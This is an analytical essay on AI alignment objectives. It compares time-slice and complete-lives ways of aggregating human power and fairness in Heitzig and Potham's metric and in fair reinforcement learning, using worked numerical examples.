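The alternative first calculates each person's long-term power, which Heitzig and Potham call L_h, and then combines these values into a score for everybody, L′.

| Symbol | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| L_h | One person's power over their future | −log2 of the expected value of S^ρ, where S is the sum of γ_rh^k × 2^(−ηI) over all moments |
| L′ | Everybody's long-term power | −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξL_h) over all people |

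The discount factor γ_rh can differ from person to person, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that the person's life expectancy could help determine it. Although they call L_h "lifetime power", it covers only the time from now on.

They give four reasons, which they call pragmatic, for preferring the time-slice order. The first is that it provides P, a measure of everybody's present power, which helps in thinking about the balance between generations or between humanity and AI. The second is that an AI system can treat −2^(−ηP) as a reward at each step, which makes it possible to use standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The third concerns using the score differently, as a limit on what a system may do while it helps a particular user. The fourth is that applied welfare economics customarily uses this order in long-term contexts.

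None of these reasons is an argument that inequality at a moment matters more than inequality between lives. The first seems weak, because a designer could calculate P for information and still use L′ to guide the system's choices. The second is stronger. With ρ = 1, each L_h has its own recursive formula, so a system could estimate the values person by person. But L′ is a nonlinear function of those values and can't be written as a sum of single rewards for each step.

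The limit proposed in the third reason inherits the problem with Turns. One version permits an action only if the expected value of −2^(−L) at the next step is at least −2^(−ηP)/(1 − γ_r), which is the value of keeping everybody's combined power at its present level forever. Suppose A has 3 bits and B has 1, and B's turn is due. Keeping A at 3 and B at 1 forever would hold P constant and so satisfy the limit, even though B would lose every future turn.

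### An example in which the ranking reverses

The numbers from here on are illustrative, because Heitzig and Potham don't work through a case in which the two formulas disagree. Let ξ = 2, η = 1 and ρ = 1, with no uncertainty or discounting. (Their axioms require a discount factor below 1, but 0.99 would give almost the same scores.) The two cases to compare are Turns and a version of fixed dominance in which A has 4 bits and B has 1 in both periods.

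In the time-slice order, we square each shortage and add up the squares. Under Turns, the shortages in each period are 1/8 and 1/2. Their squares add up to 17/64 per period and 34/64 over both periods, so the score is −log2(34/64), or 0.91. Under fixed dominance, the shortages are 1/16 and 1/2, the squares add up to 65/256 per period, and the score is 0.98. Fixed dominance scores slightly better in each period because A has an extra bit, while B's shortage is the same as the weaker person's under Turns.

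In the complete-lives order, we add up each person's shortages before squaring. Under Turns, A and B each have 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8. The squares add up to 50/64, so the score is 0.36. Under fixed dominance, A has 1/8 but B has 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The squares add up to 65/64, so the score is −0.02. Turns therefore ranks above fixed dominance, the reverse of their ranking in the time-slice order.

| Policy | Time-slice score (L) | Complete-lives score (L′) |
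|---|---|---|
| Equal (2 and 2 bits) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Small gap (2.5 and 1.5 bits) | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| Fixed dominance (4 and 1 bits) | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Turns (3 and 1 bits, swapped) | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Fixed dominance (3 and 1 bits) | 0.91 | −0.09 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because the two formulas scale the bits differently. Equal ranks first in both columns, so the order matters only when equal power throughout isn't available.

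Because the system chooses probabilistically, a small difference in score does limited harm. With β_r = 5, a system using the time-slice order would be about 1.25 times as likely to choose the 4-and-1 version of fixed dominance as Turns. A system using the complete-lives order would be about 3.7 times as likely to choose Turns as the 4-and-1 version.

Small gap ranks above Turns in both columns. In the simple scores at the start, the complete-lives order put Turns first. Those scores measured a life by its total bits, whereas L_h also falls when a person's power is uneven over time. With η = 1, Turns overtakes Small gap in the complete-lives order only when ξ exceeds about 5.4.

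L_h also answers Cass's worry that a good total can hide a long period without autonomy. Four bits in the first period and none in the second give shortages of 1/16 and 1, so L_h is about −0.09, while two bits in each period give an L_h of 1. No number of options in one period can make up for having no choice in the other.

### How much inequality aversion Turns needs

Whether the complete-lives order ranks Turns above fixed dominance depends on ξ, even though Turns makes the two lives equal. The next table again uses η = 1, and both policies now contain the same levels, 3 bits and 1 bit.

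| ξ | Turns, L′ | Fixed dominance, L′ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.66 | −0.58 | Fixed dominance |
| 1 | −0.32 | −0.32 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.09 | Turns |

Under fixed dominance, A's long-term power is 2 bits and B's is 0. Under Turns, each has 0.68 bits. Their total is lower under Turns, 1.36 bits instead of 2, because changing places makes both lives uneven, which lowers L_h. Turns ranks above fixed dominance only if equality between the lives is worth more than this loss.

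The threshold is ξ = 1 for every η. If the term 2^(−ηI) is a in a person's strong period and b in a weak period, taking turns gives both people a + b, while fixed dominance gives one person 2a and the other 2b. The totals are equal, so the ranking depends on the effect of raising each person's amount to the power ξ. If ξ is above 1, the power function curves upwards, so the unequal pair has the larger sum after this step and the lower score. Below 1 it curves the other way, and the ranking reverses. With a different ρ, the product ξρ replaces ξ.

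The threshold rises if the dominant person has more options than anybody has under Turns. If A has 4 bits, B has 1, and η = 1, Turns ranks higher only when ξ exceeds about 1.35. So a designer who adopts the complete-lives order to rank turn-taking above permanent rule also has to check ξ.

When ρ = 1 and everybody has the same discount factor, each order reduces to a plain sum over all cells at one setting, which is η = 1 for the time-slice score and ξ = 1 for the complete-lives score. At ξ = η = 1 the two sums are identical and the orders coincide, as Mongin and Pivato's theorem would lead us to expect. Setting both parameters to 2 wouldn't make the orders coincide, although Berger and Emmerling's orders agree whenever the two aversions are equal. Their first step returns an amount in the original units, but P doesn't, because it rises by ξ bits when everybody gains 1 bit.

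### Taking turns or moving in step

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) derives an earlier version of the objective with fewer axioms. This version has only the time-slice order. It is the later formula with ρ = 1, apart from a transformation that leaves the ranking unchanged. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, the value at which one person's last binary choice gains its protection, and requires η to be greater than 1. The 2026 paper only requires both to be positive.

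The choice of ξ matters when converting the older version to the complete-lives order, because at ξ = 1 the converted score would be a plain sum and would still give Turns and fixed dominance the same value. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot in a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside in all five training runs, but the grid contained only one human, so the experiment can't show which order works better.

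The requirement on η means that, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) say, the system should generally prefer two people alternating between 1 and 2 bits, with one at 2 while the other is at 1, to both having 1 bit and then both having 2. With their experimental value of η = 1.1 and no discounting, the difference is small, with total penalties of about 1.46 in the first case and 1.47 in the second.

This reverses what McKerlie's objection to the lords and peasants would suggest. The time-slice score with η above 1 penalizes moments when everybody is weak, and alternation avoids such moments. The In step case gives both people 3 bits and then 1. With ξ = 2 and η = 2, the time-slice score is 2.83 for Turns and 1.99 for In step. The two tie at η = 1, and In step scores higher only when η is below 1.

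So combining people first isn't enough to express the view that inequality at a time is bad in itself. The formula penalizes both inequality at each moment and differences between moments, and the second penalty can outweigh the first. The complete-lives order gives Turns and In step the same score for every ξ and η, since each person has one strong period and one weak one in both.

### Tossing a coin for permanent rule

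Instead of taking turns, A and B could toss a fair coin before period 1. The winner has 3 bits in both periods and the loser has 1. With ρ = 1, the complete-lives formula gives this lottery the same score as Turns.

This happens because L_h takes the expected value over the coin toss before the formula compares the two people. Before the toss, A and B each have an even chance of shortages that total 1/4 or 1. The average is 5/8, which is also each person's total under Turns, so the formula treats them as equal. L′ is 0.36, but the score for what follows the toss is −0.09 whichever way the coin lands.

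The result is even less attractive when the prize is larger. If the winner gets 4 bits and the loser 1, each person's average is 9/16 and L′ is 0.66, well above the 0.36 for Turns. The formula would rank a single draw for permanent domination above regular alternation, even though both possible outcomes of the draw score −0.02.

Economists know this as the difference between ex ante and ex post inequality aversion. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) illustrates it with a policy that gives one of two people an income of 1 and the other 0, with equal probability. If we first calculate each person's expected income, both have 1/2 and the policy looks perfectly equal. If we instead judge each possible result and then average the judgements, the policy is no better than giving the 1 to a particular person for certain. The first method accounts for the fairness of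 an equal chance but not for the unequal result, and the second does the opposite.

Heitzig and Potham's time-slice formula uses the second method. It gives 0.91 for the coin toss, Turns and fixed dominance at 3 and 1 bits. Their appendix therefore makes two changes, combining times before people and taking the expected value before comparing people. The complete-lives view doesn't require the second change. A formula could add up each person's shortages over one possible future, compare the people within that future, and then average over futures. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, Turns would still score 0.36, but the coin toss would drop to −0.09. The drawback is that the calculation would no longer break down into single steps, even with ρ = 1.

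Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, treat both choices as cases of one dilemma, whether to combine the rows or the columns of a table first. They find that most papers in their field pick an order without discussing it. Their guidelines favour ex post over ex ante fairness, which here means judging the coin toss by its results.

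A less drastic remedy is to raise ρ. With ρ = 2, the average of A's squared totals is 0.53 for the coin toss and 0.39 for Turns, so A's long-term power is higher under Turns, and so is B's. But a larger ρ penalizes the coin toss only for the risk to each person. If A and B didn't mind risk, the objection that one of them will end up ruling the other would not affect the score.

### When the next turn already counts

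In all these examples the bits were fixed in advance. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, though, a person's power at a moment includes goals they can attain later, so someone who is out of power now but will soon have a turn counts as more powerful than their current options alone suggest.

The discount factor determines how much waiting lowers I. A delay of n steps multiplies every C by γ_h^n, which changes I by ζ × n × log2 γ_h. With γ_h = 0.99, a value that Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 experiment, and ζ = 2, each step lowers I by about 0.029 bits, so waiting 10 steps lowers it by about 0.29 bits and waiting 100 steps by about 2.9. If eight goals are open to whoever is in charge, a person who must wait 10 steps for all of them has 2.71 bits, and one who must wait 100 steps has 0.1.

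Now suppose that two of the eight goals are always open to both people, and the other six only to the person in charge. A and B take turns in charge indefinitely. In the table, each turn is one period, the waiting person's power is measured at the start of the wait, and again ξ = 2 and η = 1.

| Arrangement | Weaker person's bits | Time-slice score | Complete-lives score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of 10 steps | 2.79 | 3.77 | 2.78 |
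| Turns of 100 steps | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Turns of 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Fixed dominance (4 and 1 bits) | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

If turns last 10 steps, the two people are almost equal at every moment. Under both orders, the arrangement ranks far above fixed dominance and just below permanent equality at 3 bits, which would score 4 and 3. The reversal returns only when turns last longer than about 240 steps. The choice of order therefore matters mostly when turns are long or when people can't postpone their goals.

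Many goals have to be achieved by a certain time. Being in charge on Saturday does not help a person attend a funeral on Friday. Heitzig and Potham (2025) allow goals that refer to a particular point in time, and a turn that comes too late does not help someone attain them. If most of the possible goals are tied to a date, alternation will look almost as unequal as it did with fixed bits.

The length of a step matters as well. If two castes swap every twenty years and a step is a year, the wait is 20 steps, which loses about 0.6 bits. If a step is a day, the wait is about 7,300 steps, and at the same discount factor the later turn is worth practically nothing now. A designer who shortens the steps should move γ_h closer to 1. Otherwise the same society will count as nearly equal or as grossly unequal depending on how finely the model divides time.

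The forward-looking measure also protects B somewhat in the time-slice order, because C depends on what the AI system will do. If the system's policy is to cancel all of B's turns, B's power immediately drops from 2.79 bits to 1 bit in the 10-step case, and P drops too. A limit that compared P with and without the cancellation would detect the loss. This protection weakens as turns get longer, and it covers only future turns.

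### Counting one option many times

Adding up forward-looking power over a life seems to count the same option twice if my power today includes what I can do tomorrow and my power tomorrow includes it again.

A person who can make one irreversible choice among eight goals, at any of ten moments, has 3 bits before choosing and 0 bits afterwards, when only the chosen goal is within reach. Assume η = 1 and no discounting. If they choose right after the first moment, their shortages add up to 1/8 + 9 and L_h is −3.19. If they never choose, the shortages add up to 10/8 and L_h is −0.32. Both lives offered the same single choice, but the second scores almost 3 bits higher because the option stayed open and counted at every moment.

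Heitzig and Potham notice a version of this effect and present it as a reason for caution in the AI system. Before carrying out an irreversible command, the system may ask for confirmation, partly to catch mistakes and partly because delay leaves the person with the power to decide for longer. They argue that it will eventually obey, since otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. In their example, where people make errors 10% of the time, γ_h is 0.99 and the system counts only power at that moment, it asks once before acting. The 2025 version gave two requests for the same numbers because its formula left out the delay in the first round. They added there that a system that also counts later power would ask more often.

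Double counting affects both orders, since both sum over time, but it matters more for the compensation argument behind the complete-lives order. If B's power in period 1 already includes B's options in period 2, part of the compensation is counted in period 1 and again in period 2, when B's turn comes.

One solution comes from earlier work on designing AI systems to avoid needless side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave a system an extra reward at each step for its own ability to complete an unknown future task. They interpreted the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues. The extra reward therefore has full weight at the final step and a weight of 1 − γ, the probability that the current task ends, at each earlier step. The discounted weights add up to 1 over an episode, so the discounted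 sum of these rewards is an average over the times when the new task might begin.

We can read γ_r or γ_rh in the same way. Multiplying the sum over moments by 1 − γ_r doesn't change any ranking, and over an unlimited future it turns the sum into the average value at a randomly timed moment. The score then measures how much choice people would have if they settled on a goal at that moment. No option counts twice, because only one moment counts. It also makes sense that the person who keeps the choice open scores higher, since they are more likely to still have it when they find out what they want.

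On this reading, however, a life under Turns is itself a lottery. Without discounting over the two periods, the moment is equally likely to fall in A's strong period or A's weak one. The coin toss for permanent rule gives A the same chances, which is why the two policies tie when ρ = 1. The later turn only gives B a fair chance of being the stronger person at that moment, and no longer repays B for anything that happened in period 1.

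## People who had little power before the AI arrived

The examples so far start when the AI system arrives and ignore how much power people had before. Suppose that A had 3 bits of power and B had 1 for the first twenty years of their adult lives. An AI system now decides how they will share 4 bits for the next and last twenty years of their lives. The table treats each twenty years as one period and uses the same scores as before, total bits minus half a bit for every bit of gap between A and B.

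| Split for the next twenty years | Complete lives, past included | Complete lives, from now on | Time slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3, B 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| A 2, B 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| A 1, B 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

If the past counts, the complete-lives order favours reversing the dominance, because that gives A and B a lifetime total of 4 each. The time-slice order favours giving them 2 each. Leaving out the past would not change this, because the first period adds the same 3 points to every option.

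The middle column also favours 2 and 2, although it adds up each person's power before comparing people. That is the complete-lives order, but the column leaves out half of each life, so it doesn't represent the complete-lives view. The lifetime formula in Heitzig and Potham's appendix has the same limitation. Their main formula excludes the past by an axiom called prefix independence, under which adding the same opening moments to every option must not change the ranking. A's twenty years of dominance are the same under every option, so they don't affect the ranking.

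Even if we count the past, the case for a full reversal depends on measuring a life by its plain total. The appendix formula also penalizes uneven lives, so if we extended it back over the first period, with ξ = 2 and η = 1, the best split would give A about 1.67 bits and B about 2.33.

### Future-directed egalitarianism

McKerlie discusses future-directed egalitarianism, which gives the past a fundamentally different moral importance from the present and future. On the version that matches the middle column, we try to equalize what remains of each person's life. Kappel points out that this kind of asymmetry doesn't depend on distance in time, so a shortage that ended yesterday counts for as little as one that ended thirty years ago.

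Future-directed egalitarianism gives the same result as the time-slice order for A and B only because they have a single period left. If they had two, a future-directed egalitarian could accept A having 3 bits and B having 1 in the first period, then the reverse in the second, since their remaining totals would be equal. The time-slice order would still count the gap in each period as a defect.

The view is attractive because nothing the system does can improve B's first twenty years. But its ranking of the plans changes over time. Before the first period, letting A dominate and then B scores 8, while letting A dominate and then sharing power equally scores 7. Twenty years later, equal sharing scores 4 and letting B dominate scores 3, so the system now has reason to cancel the turn B has been waiting for.

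With more periods, the system could postpone B's turn repeatedly. Suppose there are four periods, and in each one the system can split 4 bits between A and B as 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3. In the first period it gives A 3 and B 1, planning to reverse the split in the second and share equally after that. This plan ties with equal sharing throughout for the highest possible score. In the second period the system counts only the periods that remain, so it can make the same plan again, and it can do so once more in the third. In the last period it shares equally. A ends up with 11 bits and B with 5, although every decision had a top score when the system made it. A system that counted the past would have to start favoring B by the third period, and both would end up with 8.

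Kappel raises a related worry about future-directed priority, the view that we should always do most for those who will be worse off from now on. Such a policy may be hard to carry out because our aims would keep changing. He notes that McKerlie discusses a similar objection to the equality-based version.

### What B can claim and what A can answer

B's claim rests on the idea that later options can make up for an earlier lack of them. If they can, it is hard to see why this should hold only for shortages after the system's installation, since the installation date does not measure what B has missed. If the same system had arrived twenty years earlier and planned a period of dominance for each person, B's turn would have been part of the plan.

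B's claim assumes that a person's life has enough unity for a benefit at fifty to make up for a loss at thirty. McKerlie considers how Derek Parfit's account of personal identity might weaken this assumption. If being the same person consists only in psychological connections, we may think there is less to the unity of a life and give that unity less moral weight. But McKerlie questions whether our ordinary belief that this unity matters depends on identity being anything more than those connections. If it doesn't, Parfit's account does not undermine B's claim.

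A can answer with McKerlie's objection in the case of the lords and peasants, that a reversal would add a second period of dominance. A would be the weaker party this time, and may have done nothing wrong to gain the earlier advantage. The objection is especially strong for anyone who cares about relational equality, the ideal that people relate as equals and no one is subject to another's command. A defender of the complete-lives view can reply that sharing power equally in the second period also has a drawback, because it leaves A with 5 bits over both periods and B with 3.

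If A and B have more time left, the system can make the reversal milder. B's shortfall is 2 bits for twenty years, or 40 bit-years. A split of 1.5 bits for A and 2.5 for B over another forty years would make up for this, and A's shortfall would never exceed 1 bit, half of what B faced.

Galanis and Veneziani separate claims for compensation from the choice of an ideal distribution. They argue that a government that wants equality needs to know both what arrangement to aim for and how to reach it from an unequal start. An AI system could likewise aim for 2 and 2 among people whose adult lives begin under it, while temporarily favouring B as part of the transition. This temporary compensation would then be no reason to adopt alternating dominance permanently.

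### Responsibility and poor records

Some past inequalities result from people's own choices. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) gives the example of Al and Bill, who are the same age. Al was born rich, lived well and wasted his wealth. Bill was born poor and lived on little, but saved carefully. Al is now poorer than Bill, but it isn't obvious that Bill should have to support him.

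Counting past consumption seems to account for responsibility, because Al's waste shows up as high consumption in earlier years. Counting past power can have the opposite effect, because people who use up their options through irreversible choices have few bits afterwards, and a score that adds up bits will count those years as a shortage to be made up. If B had 1 bit because B gave away the rest, the complete-lives score would still be higher with the reversal. Holding people responsible for their choices would require knowing why they had so little power, and a table of bits doesn't contain that information.

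The table may be unreliable. Governments keep records of income, but nobody recorded how many goals B could have attained twenty years ago, including goals B didn't have. The system would have to reconstruct what people would have done if they had had different goals, in a period it never observed.

However, poor records don't necessarily justify ignoring the past. Suppose there is a 75% chance that A was the stronger person and a 25% chance that it was B, with the same levels of 3 and 1. Reversing the supposed dominance scores 8 if the record is right and 6 if it is wrong, for an average of 7.5, while equal sharing scores 7 either way. With this penalty, full reversal is best whenever the record is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the lifetime gap, large mistakes matter more, so doubt about the past leads to partial compensation, with 1.5 bits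 for A and 2.5 for B as the best split.

### Three requirements that conflict

Miyagishima proves that a society can't always reduce inequality regardless of the past without giving up one of two other requirements. The proof concerns consumption, and it works even if everybody has the same preferences. In plain words, the three requirements are:

- **Pareto:** if everybody's life from now on is better under one plan, that plan is better, and if everybody is indifferent between two plans, they are equally good.
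- **Time consistency:** if two plans have the same first period, the ranking between them stays the same once that period is over.
- **Transfer to the worst-off:** if people's consumption will stay constant from now on and one person has nothing, it is an improvement to give that person something from someone better off, as long as the giver still has more. What happened earlier makes no difference.

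The two-person example in the proof uses a discount factor of one half, so each period counts half as much as the one before. A constant amount in every later period is worth the same in total as that amount counted once in the first period. Each person's total in the table below is therefore the first amount plus the later constant amount. The names in the table come from the story of Al and Bill.

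| Plan | Al: first period, then always | Al's total | Bill: first period, then always | Bill's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, then 0 | 20 | 0, then 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20, then 2 | 22 | 0, then 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8, then 12 | 20 | 8, then 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 8, then 14 | 22 | 8, then 0 | 8 |

After the first period, plan 1 leaves Al with nothing, while plan 2 gives him 2 of Bill's 10 units, so the transfer requirement ranks plan 2 higher. By time consistency, plan 2 must also have ranked higher at the start. Al and Bill are each indifferent at the start between plans 1 and 3, and between plans 2 and 4, because their totals are the same. By Pareto, plan 4 must therefore rank above plan 3 at the start, and by time consistency it must still do so after the first period. But plan 4 then leaves Bill with nothing while Al has 14, so the transfer requirement ranks plan 3 higher, which is a contradiction.

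Moving from plan 1 to plan 2 raises the richer man's lifetime total from 20 to 22 and lowers the poorer man's from 10 to 8, even though the move appears to help a poor man.

The scores for A and B each avoid the contradiction by violating a different requirement. We can apply Pareto to these scores only if we treat a person's total bits as the measure of how well their life goes.

| Score | Requirement that it violates | Split that it favours |
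|---|---|---|
| Complete lives, past included | Transfer to the worst-off | A 1, B 3 |
| Complete lives, from now on | Time consistency | A 2, B 2 |
| Time slices | Pareto | A 2, B 2 |

The time-slice score violated Pareto earlier, when it ranked a steady 1.6 bits each above Turns. This may matter less for power than for consumption. Pareto is compelling for consumption because Al and Bill don't mind when they consume. A measure of power excludes what people want by design, so we can't use A's preferences to show that 3 bits and then 1 are as good as 2 bits throughout. Someone who doubts that power in one period can replace power in another has a reason to reject Pareto here and keep the other two requirements.

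If all scores had to ignore the past, they could take little account of inequality between lives. Miyagishima cites Stéphane Zuber's (2011) result that, when everyone discounts the future at the same rate, a continuous score must be additive if it satisfies a strong form of Pareto, is time-consistent and doesn't depend on history. An additive score that weighs A's and B's total bits equally gives the same value to all three splits.

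### A form of equity that includes the past

Miyagishima keeps Pareto and time consistency but replaces the transfer requirement with one that applies only to lives in which consumption is constant from the beginning. Among such lives, narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person never makes things worse, however much the better-off person loses. Miyagishima reasons that this restriction removes the problem of responsibility, because people can't be responsible for an inequality that has existed since the start.

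Together with a technical condition about continuity, these requirements imply a single rule. For each person, we find the constant level of consumption that, from the beginning, would have been just as good for them as everything they have consumed and will consume. We then choose the plan in which the lowest of these levels is highest. The levels are 10 for Al and 5 for Bill under plan 1, and 11 and 4 under plan 2. We therefore choose plan 1, which leaves Al with nothing in every later period.

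That result is harsh, although Miyagishima says it would be too harsh to leave people in severe poverty even if they were imprudent. The rule does help Al if he becomes poor enough relative to Bill over their whole lives. If Bill were going to have 30 units in every later period instead of 10, his constant level would be 15 and Al's would still be 10, so the rule would support a transfer to Al. But the rule guarantees no minimum, and it applies in the same way whether Al lost his money through waste or bad luck.

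If we measure lives in total bits, the same rule tells the system to give A 1 bit and B 3, since no other split gives the worse-off person as much over both periods. A less extreme concern for equality would often lead to the same split. Miyagishima derives the extreme rule from a milder requirement, which favours transfers only between people with the same preferences and the same past. The derivation also requires that people's preferences not affect the ranking of constant lives. Without this condition, many milder rules remain possible, including sums that give extra weight to gains in lives with low totals.

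If a designer discounts time, the discounting has to begin with the first period, because restarting it at each decision would make the system time-inconsistent. Early years therefore weigh more than later ones. At a discount factor of 0.97 per year, the twenty years ahead of A and B have only about 54% of the weight of the twenty behind them. To make their discounted totals equal, the system would have to give A 0.16 bits and B 3.84. The longer B has waited, the more compensation B needs, much as a debt grows with interest. A designer who doesn't think early shortages should grow in this way should give all years the same weight.

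### When one life is shorter

So far, A and B have lived equally long. Two other people, C and D, are born at the same time and each have 2 bits in every year of their lives. C dies at 40 and D at 80. If we compare only people who are alive, there is no inequality in any year. Their lifetime sums are 80 and 160 bit-years, but their yearly averages are both 2 bits.

Suppose a system knows from the start when C and D will each die, controls how they divide 4 bits while both are alive, and can give D only 2 bits after C dies.

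| Split while both are alive | C's sum | D's sum | C's average | D's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C 2, D 2 | 80 | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| C 3, D 1 | 120 | 120 | 3 | 1.5 |

A system designed to equalize averages will share power equally between C and D even though C will die early, while one designed to equalize sums will let C dominate D for forty years. If the system learns of C's early death only at year 20, equalizing sums requires giving C 4 bits and D none, which leaves D without any choice for twenty years.

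Summing power over a lifetime can also make two people count as equal when one has more power in every year they are both alive. Someone with 1 bit of power for 80 years has the same sum as someone with 2 bits for 40 years, even though the second person has twice as many attainable goals in each shared year.

Averages have a worse defect, because living longer can lower a person's average. Suppose a treatment would let C live to 60, with 1 bit in each of the extra years. C's sum would rise from 80 to 100, but the average would fall from 2 to about 1.67. A system that tried to raise averages would have a reason to withhold the treatment. We could avoid this by dividing everyone's total by the same number of years, say 80, but then we would be comparing sums again.

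Summing power over a life also fits the judgement in McKerlie's rescue case that a twenty-year-old has a stronger claim than a sixty-year-old. If both have had 2 bits of power every year, the younger person has had 40 bit-years and the older one 120, while their averages are the same. But when a system divides power among people who will all go on living, it should compare their whole expected lives, because comparing totals to date would count against people merely for being older.

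Usually nobody knows who will die early. Galanis and Veneziani note that treating people alike at each stage of life doesn't guarantee equality over whole lives if the length of life is uncertain, though it can still make people's expected lifetime totals equal. If C and D each have an even chance of dying at 40 or 80, then 2 bits a year gives both an expected 120 bit-years, and a system that compares expected totals would make no correction. A system that compares actual totals could give people more power early. With 3 bits a year before 40 and 1 bit a year afterwards, the short life would contain 120 bit-years and the long one 160, which halves the gap but leaves the survivors with fewer options in old age.

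Marc Fleurbaey, Marie-Louise Leroux and Gregory Ponthière addressed this problem for consumption in 2014. According to Miyagishima, they start from the principle that people who die early should be compensated, and derive a rule that favours the worst-off. They argue that such people can't be held responsible for their short lives, but they don't consider choices that may shorten a life. A system that followed their rule would have to decide separately whether to compensate a mountaineer in the same way as someone with an inherited disease.

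A designer also has to decide what the table should contain after someone dies. Leaving the cells blank would be dangerous in Heitzig and Potham's main formula, which adds up people's shortages. Under one of their axioms, adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the combined score, so deleting C at death raises the score as much as making C infinitely powerful would. Their framework avoids this as long as the set of people stays fixed, because the dead remain in the sum. If C has 0 bits after death, C's shortage rises from 1/4 to 1, so even the time-slice order gives the system a reason to keep C alive.

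## Learning systems that remember past shares and systems that do not

A system that compares whole lives needs a record of what each person has already had, even if it has been in charge from the start. In reinforcement learning, a system observes the current state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes total reward. The rewards it has already collected add the same amount to every option, so the best policy can depend on the current state alone.

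### Why past totals can change the best action

The past matters once the system has to be fair about totals. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best action in the same state depends on earlier rewards. A system can give one last unit of reward to either of two people. Its score is a weighted sum of their totals, with more weight on the smaller one, say 2 against 1. If the totals so far are 10 and 2, giving the unit to the second person scores 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, while giving it to the first scores 2 × 2 + 11 = 15, so the second person should get it. If the totals so far are 2 and 10, the first person should get it.

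If we scored each step separately and then added up the scores, past shares would not affect the result, and the last unit would be worth 1 whoever received it. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, stress this difference between the welfare of summed rewards and the sum of each step's welfare. One of their examples is an AI assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members prefer different desserts. Suppose there are two members and one dessert a week, worth 1 to the person who likes it and 0 to the other. Fan and colleagues mostly use the geometric mean as their score, which for two people is the square root of the product. Over four weeks, alternating gives totals of 2 and 2 and a score of 2, while always buying the same dessert gives totals of 4 and 0 and a score of 0. Scored week by week, both policies get 0, because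 one person goes without every week.

The assistant could alternate by following a calendar, without a record of past desserts. It needs a record when chance affects who gets what. In another example from Fan and colleagues, one of n people, chosen at random, first receives 1 unit. The system then gives 1 unit to everyone except one person it chooses. If it leaves out the person who already has a unit, everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. Otherwise somebody ends up with nothing and the geometric mean is 0. A system with access only to the current state leaves out the right person with probability 1/n, so with ten people it averages 0.1, while a system with a record always scores 1.

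The usual remedy is to include each person's running total in the state. Siddique and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change in the score of these totals. With totals of 10 and 2 the score is 14, so giving the last unit to the second person earns a reward of 2 and giving it to the first earns 1. Over a whole run these changes add up to the score of the final totals, apart from a constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning can optimize a complete-lives score. But the running totals start at zero in each run, so they leave out whatever people had before the system arrived. If the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum with fixed weights, the running totals are redundant, as *AETDICE* (2026) points out.

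Siddique and colleagues use the running totals to adjust systems that have already learned to maximize total reward. They leave the original system unchanged and attach a second network, which takes the totals as input and shifts the choice towards fairer actions. In one simulation, the system harvests four crops, which stand in for people. For one standard learning method, the adjustment did much less for the least-harvested crop than training for fairness from the beginning. It raised the total reward from about 700 to 804, but the lowest harvest stayed close to zero, at 0.03. The system trained for fairness raised the lowest harvest to 52, with a smaller total of 483.

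Even with a perfect record of past shares, finding the best policy can be very hard. Fan and colleagues imagine a system that receives items one at a time and must give each to one person. The system knows every item in advance, so chance plays no part. Finding the policy with the highest geometric mean of people's totals still means solving a well-known problem of dividing indivisible goods. On a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case. A score that judges each step separately avoids this difficulty here, because giving away one item doesn't affect which items come next.

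### Fairness in results and fairness on average

A system does not need a record of past shares if fairness concerns only people's expected totals. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate the best policy for that aim when the system knows how its environment works. They treat the probability of each combination of state and action at each step as an unknown. Each person's expected total is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so finding the fairest policy is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The resulting policy depends on the current state, the step number and chance, but not on what anyone has already received.

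For example, a system might toss a fair coin at each of ten steps to decide whether A or B gets an item. Each can expect five items, so the policy is fair on average, but the items split five and five in only about a quarter of runs. A system that remembered past shares could guarantee an even split. The coin toss for permanent rule raised the same issue, because Heitzig and Potham's lifetime formula also takes averages before comparing people.

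Siddique and colleagues seem to conflate the two aims. They say they want fairness between average totals, but their method with running totals maximizes the average fairness of actual totals. These aims can favour different policies when outcomes are uncertain.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares the options in a simulation of a month's work at a small company. Three employees share three tasks that expose them to toxins, and more skilled employees absorb less. The score falls steeply around a daily dose of 25 units and a monthly dose of 400. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled always does the least toxic one, the three daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8 units, leaving aside random variation. Nobody exceeds the daily limit, but the most skilled employee exceeds the monthly one, absorbing 525 units.

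| What the score judges | Technical name | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Each day separately | Returns of scalarised rewards | Mostly keep employees on the tasks that match their skill |
| Each person's total in an actual month | Expected scalarised returns | Rotate tasks so that everybody stays near 400, with some days above the daily limit |
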